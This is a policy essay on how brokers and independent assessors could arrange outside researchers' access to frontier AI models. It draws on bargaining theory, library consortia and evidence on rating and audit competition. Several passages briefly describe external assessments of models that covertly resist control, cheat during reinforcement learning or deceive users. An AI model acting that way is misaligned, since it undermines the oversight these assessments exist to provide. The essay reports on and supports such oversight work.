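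The first auction is likely to be more competitive than the second. By the second, the previous winner will have a secure building, trained staff and the developers' trust, while a challenger would have to start from nothing. Much of this investment is a sunk cost, which the owner couldn't recover by selling up. Costs can be subadditive (lower for one provider than for several) without being sunk. Joskow's *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007) discusses this case under contestable markets, which a newcomer can enter and leave without losing its investment. A converted office with a few locked-down laptops might come close to this, but a Level 5 building would not.

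Choosing the length of the contract is also difficult. If the operator must recover $60 million in construction costs, a three-year contract adds $20 million a year to its bid and a 15-year one adds only $4 million, ignoring interest. But 15 years is a long time in AI security. In two years, RAND went from calling Level 5 impossible to saying that one kind of Level 5 facility could be built. The funder could instead own the building and auction only the job of running it. Contracts could then be short, because new operators wouldn't have to build anything.

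A franchise works best when the buyer can specify what it wants. It is fairly easy to do this for waiting times and security tests, but hard for good judgement about unconventional research. If the franchise included merit review, a rejected team would have no other broker to try until the contract ended, however cheap the winning bid had been. This is a good reason to auction only the running of the facility and have others choose the projects.

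### Using the developer's premises

A broker may not need its own facility. Developers already have much of the necessary equipment and staff because they have to protect their model weights. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control they recommend, including secure enclaves and accounts that expire automatically. They treat most procedures and all contract terms as joint responsibilities. METR's team at Anthropic already works this way.

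Suppose each of five developers spends an extra $2 million a year on hosting visitors. The fixed cost is then $10 million, and 200 projects cost $100,000 each. The cost per project would be about the same whether the researchers came through one broker or four, so the natural-monopoly argument for a single broker largely disappears. The fixed cost moves to the developers, which already pay most of it.

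The developer then has a reason to keep visitor numbers low. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards for outside access take up staff time, and that companies may have few people with the right experience. They suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison to reduce the burden. A broker could also check a team's security once and share the result, so that each developer wouldn't have to repeat the check.

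Hosting visitors carries its own security risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A locked-down computer cannot prevent such leaks, and a researcher working in a developer's office will probably overhear more than a researcher in a separate building.

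Researchers also give up some independence. The company whose model they are testing controls the doors, the computers and the logs, and could learn which tests they are running before they finish. Researchers comparing several developers' models would also have to make several visits under different rules. A separate facility would avoid some of these problems, but only if the developers agreed to put their models in it.

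## Bargaining with developers: the lesson of library consortia

Wherever researchers work, the developer decides which models they see, whom they may question and how much they may publish. One broker negotiating for the whole field might get better terms than several negotiating separately. Economists have worked out when joint bargaining should succeed, and university libraries have tried it with the largest scientific publishers.

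### How two sides divide a deal

The standard model of bargaining comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side has an outside option, which is what it has if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If they can divide the benefit freely, each gets its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds.

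Suppose a broker's cooperation is worth 12 units to a developer, and neither side gets anything without a deal. If they split the gain equally, each gets 6, although the broker would probably take its share as better access or freer publication, not money. If the developer could get 8 by using other evaluators, the deal adds only 4 and the broker's share falls to 2. If instead the broker has a fallback worth 4, such as studying models with published weights, the deal adds 8 and the broker gets 8, its fallback of 4 plus half the gain.

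Access terms are harder to divide than money, but the two sides can trade one term for another. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If a three-week delay matters a lot to OpenAI but little to an evaluator, the evaluator could accept it in return for, say, private interviews with staff.

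### When joining forces pays

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled two groups of workers bargaining with one employer. If the groups can do each other's jobs, they do better in a joint union, because otherwise the employer can play them off against each other. If the employer needs both groups, they do better in separate unions, since either group can stop the work by itself.

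Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied buyers who merge before negotiating with a supplier. Merging strengthens their bargaining position if each extra buyer adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before, and weakens it if each adds more. Data on American cable television suggested the second case, so they concluded that cable companies merged to become more efficient rather than to bargain better with programme suppliers.

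The same arithmetic applies to brokers. Suppose one broker is worth 10 to a developer, two are worth 11 and three are worth 12. The brokers are close substitutes, because the first provides most of the benefit. If they negotiate separately and each treats the others' deals as settled, each bargains only over the 1 it adds (12 − 11) and gets half of that, so the three get 1.5 in total. If they negotiate together, the developer would lose all 12 if talks failed, so they get half of 12, or 6.

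Now suppose the values are 2, 6 and 12, so the brokers are complements, meaning each makes the others more useful. Each separate broker adds 12 − 6 = 6 and gets 3, so the three get 9 in total. A united broker still gets only 6, because uniting replaces three strong threats with one.

In general, if *n* brokers are together worth *V*(*n*) to the developer, they get *n*(*V*(*n*) − *V*(*n* − 1))/2 in total by bargaining separately and *V*(*n*)/2 by bargaining as one. They gain by uniting when the average value per broker is greater than the value the last broker adds.

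| Value of one, two and three brokers | Separate brokers, other deals settled | Separate brokers, other deals reopened | United broker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 11, 12 (substitutes) | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 4, 8, 12 (independent) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 6, 12 (complements) | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The third column does not assume that the other deals are settled. If one broker walks out, the developer renegotiates with the rest, and each broker gains as much from its deal as the developer does. Among the substitutes, a lone broker would get 5, two would get 2 each, and three get 1.25 each. These gaps are smaller than when the other deals are settled, but they run in the same direction.

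The simple version also fails when brokers are extreme complements. If three brokers are worth 12 together and nothing otherwise, each adds 12 and claims half of that. Their claims then total 18, so the developer would do better to deal with none of them.

Unity is most useful among substitutes, but it is also hardest to maintain there. If the united broker's 6 is split equally, each member gets 2. A substitute that broke ranks and signed alone would be worth 10 to the developer and could get 5, while a complement that did the same would get only 1. A coalition of substitutes therefore needs binding commitments, or members who care about more than their own terms.

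### What libraries won

Since the late 1990s, large publishers have sold university libraries a "Big Deal", a multiyear contract covering most or all of a publisher's journals at one price. The price usually depended on the library's past spending on print journals, and dropping a few unwanted titles saved little. Many contracts also barred libraries from telling one another what they paid.

Bergstrom, Courant and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Big Deal Journal Bundles*, used public-records requests to obtain contracts from American universities. In 2009 the University of Michigan paid the publisher Elsevier about $2.16 million for its bundle, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison, another large research university, paid about $1.22 million. The researchers suggested that some universities had bargained well and others may not have known that a better price was available.

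Germany's main research organisations set up Projekt DEAL to negotiate nationally for universities and research institutes. They wanted one contract that would give every member access to a publisher's journals and make articles by German authors free for anyone to read. About 200 institutions let their Elsevier contracts lapse, and some researchers gave up editorial posts at its journals. When the talks broke down in July 2018, Elsevier cut off access to new articles.

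DEAL first reached agreements with two of Elsevier's rivals, Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in 2020, at €2,750 per article in their subscription journals. Elsevier settled in September 2023, at a starting fee of €2,550 per article in most of its subscription journals. By then, many German researchers had gone without direct access to Elsevier's journals for about five years.

The University of California negotiated with Elsevier for all ten of its campuses, whose researchers write nearly a tenth of American research papers. It had been paying Elsevier about $11 million a year, and in February 2019 it declined to renew its subscription. Elsevier ended access to new articles that July. The next month, 31 of the university's researchers, including the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, said they would stop editorial work for Elsevier's Cell Press journals until there was a deal.

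The university went about 20 months without direct access before reaching an agreement with Elsevier in March 2021. Articles by the university's authors would be open access by default, the libraries would pay the first $1,000 of each publication fee, and Elsevier would cut the fees by 15% at most journals and by 10% at Cell Press and *The Lancet*.

Jisc, a non-profit that negotiates for British universities, got an open-access agreement from Elsevier in March 2022 without a long loss of access. For contracts starting in 2026, it negotiated with five publishers in the same round: Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage. Many universities were short of money, which made their threat to cancel more believable. But each university decides whether to sign what Jisc negotiates, so one that is short of money may turn down even a good offer.

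It is hard to say how much of this came from universities acting together. Open-access publishing was spreading anyway, and nobody knows what terms each university would have got alone. The theory doesn't obviously predict a gain either. Serving an extra library costs a publisher of electronic journals almost nothing and barely affects its sales to the others. This is the independent case in the table, where uniting makes no difference.

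One possible explanation is that authors hardly notice when one university loses access to a journal but may submit elsewhere when a whole country does. The publisher then loses more from a joint cancellation than from the same cancellations one at a time, which makes the libraries partial substitutes for one another. Consortia also pool information about prices and can afford specialist negotiators. Brokers could get some of those benefits without uniting, by publishing their terms.

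### What a broker can withhold

The library cases are an imperfect guide because a library can withhold money, while a broker for safety researchers usually pays the developer little or nothing. METR, for example, has had access to and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. If METR stopped working with a developer, that developer's income would hardly change.

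A broker can refuse to lend its credibility to a developer, and a developer that promises outside scrutiny needs somebody the public will believe. That credibility may be worth most after a scandal, but developers can wait for public attention to fade, whereas publishers lose subscription income for as long as a dispute lasts.

A broker can also withhold skilled labour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that assessors may "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The researchers who gave up editorial work for Cell Press applied similar pressure. But evaluators can be replaced to some extent. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. If that money trains enough good evaluators, existing ones will become easier to replace.

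Third, evaluators can help companies with compliance. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This gives evaluators some bargaining power as a group, but an individual evaluator has less, because a company can keep its promise by working with another one.

Suppose a united broker's help is worth 12 to a developer, but evaluators outside the coalition could provide 9 of that. The deal then adds only 3, and an even split gives the broker 1.5. To bargain well, a coalition therefore has to include most of the evaluators that regulators and the public would accept. A single broker that represented only university teams probably wouldn't have enough of them.

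The broker also has weak alternatives if negotiations fail. Californian researchers without a subscription could find a preprint, borrow through another library or email the author. Safety researchers can study open models, as METR did when it evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can investigate its internal training runs without its cooperation. A 20-month boycott could last through several generations of models, so an evaluator that exists to find dangers early will be reluctant to walk away.

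Developers have their own joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. It set out practices among its member firms for third-party assessments, to be used "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Members can exchange information through the Forum, but this doesn't mean that they bargain together.

### The terms OpenAI gave four assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a closer comparison than journals, although the four organizations negotiated only for their own staff. OpenAI made a separate agreement with each, and the terms differ considerably. thezvi quotes the main provisions of all four agreements, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays further details of Apollo's access from TechCrunch.

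| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Model internals during training |
| Duration | Four months | First phase covers one training run; length unstated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unstated |
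| Staff contact | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Listed access covers models and records, not interviews | Researchers who can provide context, with OpenAI's approval | No interview terms reported |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
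| Publication | Two reports | Findings after redaction | Its own report, with no results from internal-only models | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks, but it can also reward cheating that looks like success. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved during the training run and read records of what it did. This is a real advance on METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which did not assess the model's alignment. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

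Apollo's rules on conversations are unusually strict. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio reports that employees who are not on the approved list can still approach the assessors, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

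Transluce has editorial control of its report, but if it finds that an internal-only model deceives users more often than the released one, it cannot tell the public. It can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

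OpenAI explains these limits by saying that its protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally.

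The security reasons justify careful handling and some redactions, since training records and source code contain secrets valuable to competitors. They seem a weaker justification for preventing a private conversation with an employee, because OpenAI screens the assessors and checks their reports for confidential material before publication.

Critics see this as a retreat from the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

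Mother Jones objects to OpenAI "being able to dictate different terms to each assessor", with very different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it is not a neutral observer, but the published terms do show these differences. Some may be reasonable, because reviewing existing tests takes less time than searching for hidden misbehaviour. One assessor also has an explicit promise that OpenAI won't redact findings just for being unfavourable. If the others lack that promise, the type of work they do would not explain why.

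### Could a joint negotiator have obtained more?

Apollo Research's case shows how much an assessor may give up when it negotiates alone. On 29 September it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argued for access equivalent to an employee's. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, described its proposals as a minimal starting point. In November Apollo accepted access limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, but kept the right to describe these limits publicly. It evidently preferred these terms to no deal.

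Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, says in remarks quoted by thezvi that he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. He has reason to be critical of the company, but his account fits the published terms.

METR's experience with Anthropic is the best evidence that a joint negotiator may be unnecessary. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both originally sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, with no Anthropic veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

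A month later the same evaluator got much narrower terms from OpenAI, so the developer's willingness seems to have mattered more than the number of evaluators negotiating. However, Anthropic's concession made it harder for OpenAI to argue that such access was impractical, and a joint negotiator could have pressed that point for all four.

Whether the four should have united depends on what OpenAI wanted from them. Their technical work is largely complementary. Apollo's search for covert misbehaviour will be more useful if Transluce finds out whether OpenAI's tests are reliable, and Goodfire may be able to explain what the others observe. Each could probably bargain well alone over this work if OpenAI really wants the results. Goodfire's position looks especially strong, since thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

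Assessors are closer to substitutes as a source of public credibility. With one respected assessor, OpenAI can say that outsiders are checking its work, and a fourth adds much less. Separate negotiations also let a developer favour the assessor that asks for least. Assessors therefore have the strongest case for negotiating together over staff interviews, redaction and publication, the terms that make an assessment believable.

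A joint negotiator could plausibly have obtained for all four the terms that OpenAI had already granted to one of them, such as Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings and Transluce's direct route to the board committee. OpenAI could hardly have claimed that these terms were unworkable. It was also under unusual pressure because California sued it the same week over alleged failures to control its models. Private interviews with any willing employee also seem possible, but less certain. Full employee-level access would have been a much bigger concession, and if all four had refused to proceed without it, OpenAI might have delayed or hired other firms.

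Uniform terms could also lead developers to offer less. If Anthropic had been required to offer every evaluator, including SecureBio with its narrow brief, whatever it offered METR, it might have offered METR less, because each concession would have applied to all of them. The group's members also want different things. A company that sells interpretability tools may care most about working closely with the developer's engineers, while a non-profit watchdog may care most about publishing bad news. Rival evaluators that agreed to jointly refuse work would also need advice on competition law.

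A joint minimum would avoid some of these problems. Evaluators could agree on basic terms for interviews and publication, refuse anything below them, and negotiate separately for the rest. They already have the beginnings of a shared document in AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. For now, Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under, which is a much weaker commitment than refusing to work without them.

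University teams would need more help than this, because a developer gains little public credibility from admitting researchers few people have heard of. A broker could bundle projects the way publishers bundle journals, offering a well-known evaluator's services only to developers that also accept a certain number of university projects. But the evaluator would have to risk its own access to help the university teams, and it could usually get a deal without them.

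## What happens to standards when reviewers compete for clients

Developers can favour the broker that asks for least, and researchers can favour the one that is easiest to satisfy. The calculations about several gates mostly treated each broker's standards as fixed, however many rivals it had. If brokers relax their standards to win business, adding brokers will let in a larger number of hazardous projects than calculated.

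### Picking the best opinion or bending it

Economists who study credit ratings distinguish between shopping and catering. In shopping, a client asks several honest reviewers and uses the most favourable answer. In catering, a reviewer changes its answer to win or keep the client. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites a 2009 model of shopping by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, and a 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro in which competition encourages catering.

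Suppose a project deserves a score of 60, and honest reviewers' scores follow a bell curve around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If the client collects two scores and shows only the higher, the score shown will average 65.6. If the client picks the highest of three, it will average 68.5. With a pass mark of 70, a single reviewer would pass the project about 16% of the time, but at least one of three would pass it about 40% of the time.

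The client gains more when honest reviewers disagree more. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, the best of three scores would average only 61.7 and would almost never reach 70. Shopping is therefore probably a bigger problem for unusual research proposals than for routine laptop security checks.

Now suppose each reviewer adds 10 points to please the client. A single reviewer then passes the project 50% of the time, and at least one of three passes it 87.5% of the time. In the earlier example of 20 hazardous applications, three gates that each admitted 5% together let in an average of 2.9. If competition doubled each gate's rate to 10%, they would let in an average of 5.4.

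The remedies differ too. Griffin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which shopping does no harm if clients must disclose every rating they asked for, because readers can then allow for the missing ones. Disclosure would not fix catering, since the opinions themselves are wrong.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

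Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the ratings from Moody's and S&P changed with Fitch's market share. Between the two halves of their sample, that share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

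Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade". When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

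Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and industry profits or demand for debt. Company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that default had not become harder to foresee. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation because Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch did.

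Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 5% chance that someone finds out and the agency loses all its future profits. Honesty is more profitable if those future profits are worth more than $20 million. If a new rival cuts them from $30 million to $15 million, inflating the rating becomes more profitable.

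Griffin and colleagues looked for catering in ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the complex investments that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A bank builds a CDO from a pool of loans or bonds and divides it into layers, with the safest layers paid first. Between 1997 and 2007, about 85% of the money in top-rated (AAA) layers rated by Moody's or S&P was in layers rated by both.

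CDOs with two top ratings did worse than those with one. After allowing for the interest rate, type and year of issue, the odds of default for a CDO with only one of the two ratings were a little over a third of the odds for one with both. If shopping for ratings were the only problem, CDOs with two ratings should have been safer, because some of those with one would have failed to get a second. Investors seem to have believed they were safer, and accepted slightly lower interest on them. This made a second rating worth about $1.5 million to a typical issuer, roughly three times the agency's fee.

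The researchers then examined 716 CDOs for which they had detailed information from both agencies. Moody's and S&P used very different assumptions, and their estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, but their final ratings almost always agreed. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a CDO to be rated AAA than S&P's model did, S&P rated about 7% more of it AAA than its own model allowed. When S&P's model allowed 10% more, Moody's exceeded its own model's result by about 3.5%.

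The agencies later downgraded the CDOs with larger adjustments more, which would be surprising if the adjustments had reflected good information that the models left out. This is strong evidence of catering. The comparison of CDOs with one rating and those with two is less secure, because only 11% had a single rating from Moody's or S&P and banks may have taken their weaker products to both agencies.

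Agencies can cater to a bank without talking to each other, because the bank can tell one agency what the other has said. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable CDO. The bank brought in another agency and still got its two AAA ratings.

### Emissions tests

Car emissions tests provide evidence from a simpler market. New York State fixes the price of the test, so private garages cannot compete by charging less. They can compete by passing cars, since a motorist whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year and may take lucrative repair work elsewhere.

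*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing roughly one more car in every hundred that should fail.

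The researchers found a similar effect after allowing for each car's age, model and mileage, in case busy areas had newer cars. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among the public stations, new ones responded most strongly to competition, and the effect was larger for older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

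The effect of each rival is small compared with the cheating that already existed. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates, mostly based on an older tailpipe test, that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Reducing the number of garages would therefore remove only part of the problem, because garages would still have a reason to please motorists as long as motorists could choose where to go.

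Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that licensed many private firms to carry out the tests, 11 that ran test stations themselves, and one that gave a single private company a monopoly.

### Evidence that competition can help

Competition may improve standards when someone other than the party under review pays the reviewer. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Xia that found S&P's corporate bond ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. An investor-paid agency has little reason to favor the companies it rates, and its ratings may have made S&P's mistakes easier to spot.

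*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. It finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seems to have rated fairly leniently in order to grow. Stronger regulation weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

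The economist John Thanassoulis shows in a theoretical model that even a market with many small firms need not encourage misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising. A broker for biology and one for cybersecurity would have little reason to undercut each other's standards. However, an applicant rejected by the only broker in their field would have no other broker to try.

Some people in the ratings business have argued that competition itself was the problem. According to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise accurate ratings. He had an obvious interest in saying so, as the head of one of the two dominant agencies, but the evidence from Fitch's growth is broadly consistent with his view.

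### The Gujarat experiment

Clients can't leave for a more lenient reviewer if there is only one reviewer, or if a rule assigns them one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested assigning reviewers without reducing their number.

Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to get yearly environmental audits since 1996. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees, let the regulator withdraw their certification, and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a thorough one cost between 20,000 and 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

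Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen by lottery, in 2009 and 2010. The others continued to hire their own auditors. For the 233 factories:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random.
- A central pool of money paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $960.
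- Independent technical experts repeated the measurements from a random 20% of audit visits, usually within days. These were known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate reports earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just inside the legal limit. For soot and other particles in the air, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks at the same group of factories. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for the auditors and 14% for the back-checks, so the auditors were still understating pollution, but much less.

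Factories in the new system also had lower concentrations of pollution than the others in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The improvement did not depend on perfect enforcement, since about 30% of those in the new system failed to submit a report in each of the two years, often without punishment.

The researchers also arranged for government teams to inspect a random half of the factories more often, which raised the average from two visits a year to four. This achieved less than changing whom the auditors had to please. The inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

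The new system drew on the same local market of certified auditors as the old one, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. The auditors' reports improved even though they still had many competitors. This suggests that how reviewers are chosen and paid can matter more than how many there are.

We cannot tell from the experiment which part of the new system made the difference, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Random assignment may have mattered most, or the auditors may have needed enough money to do the work. Back-checks were probably important too, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could otherwise have collected it without doing the audit. Back-checks are easier to arrange for pollution, where a second team can take another sample from the same chimney, than for a judgement about whether a research project is worthwhile.

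### Who is the broker's client?

An access broker would have two kinds of client. Researchers would push it to be permissive, a worry that also arises when they can choose among ethics boards, and developers would push it to ask little of them. On hazards, these pressures partly offset each other, because a developer could lose its model weights or trade secrets if a broker admitted a dangerous team, and so would avoid a broker known for carelessness. But a researcher who used a helpful-only model to plan an attack would mainly harm other people, and the developer might not weigh that harm fully.

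Catering to developers may be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. When a broker agrees that researchers may not speak to staff, nobody knows what the researchers would have learned, whereas someone may eventually discover a theft by a person the broker admitted. Jefferson Public Radio describes the same pressure on AI evaluators in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

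Having a single broker would protect standards mainly against pressure from researchers, who could not take their applications to a rival. The broker would still need developers' cooperation and might soften its terms to keep it, especially if developers could turn to embedded assessors instead.

Concern for their reputation is unlikely to stop brokers from lowering their standards. Bond defaults are rare enough that investors take years to learn which rating agency was careless, and hazardous admissions would probably be even rarer. If a broker reviewed 300 applications a year and 2% were hazardous, it would see six hazardous applications a year. If it wrongly approved 10% of those instead of 5%, it would make one such mistake about every 20 months instead of every 40, and outsiders might never hear about these mistakes.

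Brokers could adapt the Gujarat system. A central office would send each application to a randomly chosen broker with the right expertise, pay a fixed fee for the review whatever the outcome, and send refused projects to another broker if the applicants appealed. Good projects would keep their second chance, but a broker could not attract more applications by being lenient. The second broker should probably see any earlier refusal, at least for the hazard check.

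The office could also test the brokers. Bennett and colleagues report that New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its emissions stations in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. The office could check an access broker undercover by submitting an invented application with a forged reference or a false affiliation. Such applications would work well for testing the hazard check, where some answers are plainly right or wrong. To test decisions about merit, the office could ask a second panel to review a sample, but disagreement between the panels wouldn't prove that either had lowered its standards.

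Assigning brokers to researchers would not reduce pressure from developers. Reducing that pressure would require developers to accept whichever broker the office assigned, on terms agreed beforehand. A developer that cooperates voluntarily could refuse, so a law or a binding contract would make the system much stronger.

### The argument over a market in AI auditors

People have had a similar debate about auditors of AI companies. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants the government to set safety standards and license private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to check whether developers meet them. A developer that opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023 and have since updated it.

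Supporters hope these organisations will compete to develop better tests, while the government decides what level of safety the tests must show. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says this division of roles could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. An organisation that failed to ensure the required level of safety could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, a power that Fathom's plan leaves out.

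In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that this market would reward speed and low cost. He points out that the credit rating agencies also had government approval, but an agency that refused an AAA rating could lose business to a more compliant rival long before it faced any penalty. He also doubts that customers will insist on strict auditors, because some may see light oversight as a sign that a company is concentrating on useful features.

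He also doubts that licensing is much of a deterrent. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. This is also an argument against having a single broker, since a regulator can more easily close a bad broker if others are ready to take over its work.

Scholl considers assigning auditors at random but says this would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too strong, because in Gujarat's second year auditors could not compete for factories but could still earn more by being accurate. AI auditors could similarly receive better pay or more assignments if later work confirmed their findings. The hard part is measuring accuracy, since there may be no quick back-check that can show an evaluator was wrong to report that a model is safe.

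Pooled payment is a less radical change. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Rotation alone would probably not be enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

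The fund would also become every assessor's most important client. If AI companies had too much influence over it, assessors might cater to the whole industry instead of one company. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the developers' Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. The independence of the non-profit's board would therefore matter a great deal.

In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also suggested that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. Evaluators examining the same model could then back-check one another by exposing omissions, but only if the company can't replace the most critical evaluator.

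### California's laws and the Frontier Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the state from January 2029. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, auditors may not have financial, business or employment interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of that audit.

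The second law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for official status as independent verification organisations if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Those that succeed must report each year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. But if someone later sues a developer over harm from its model, an SB 813 audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

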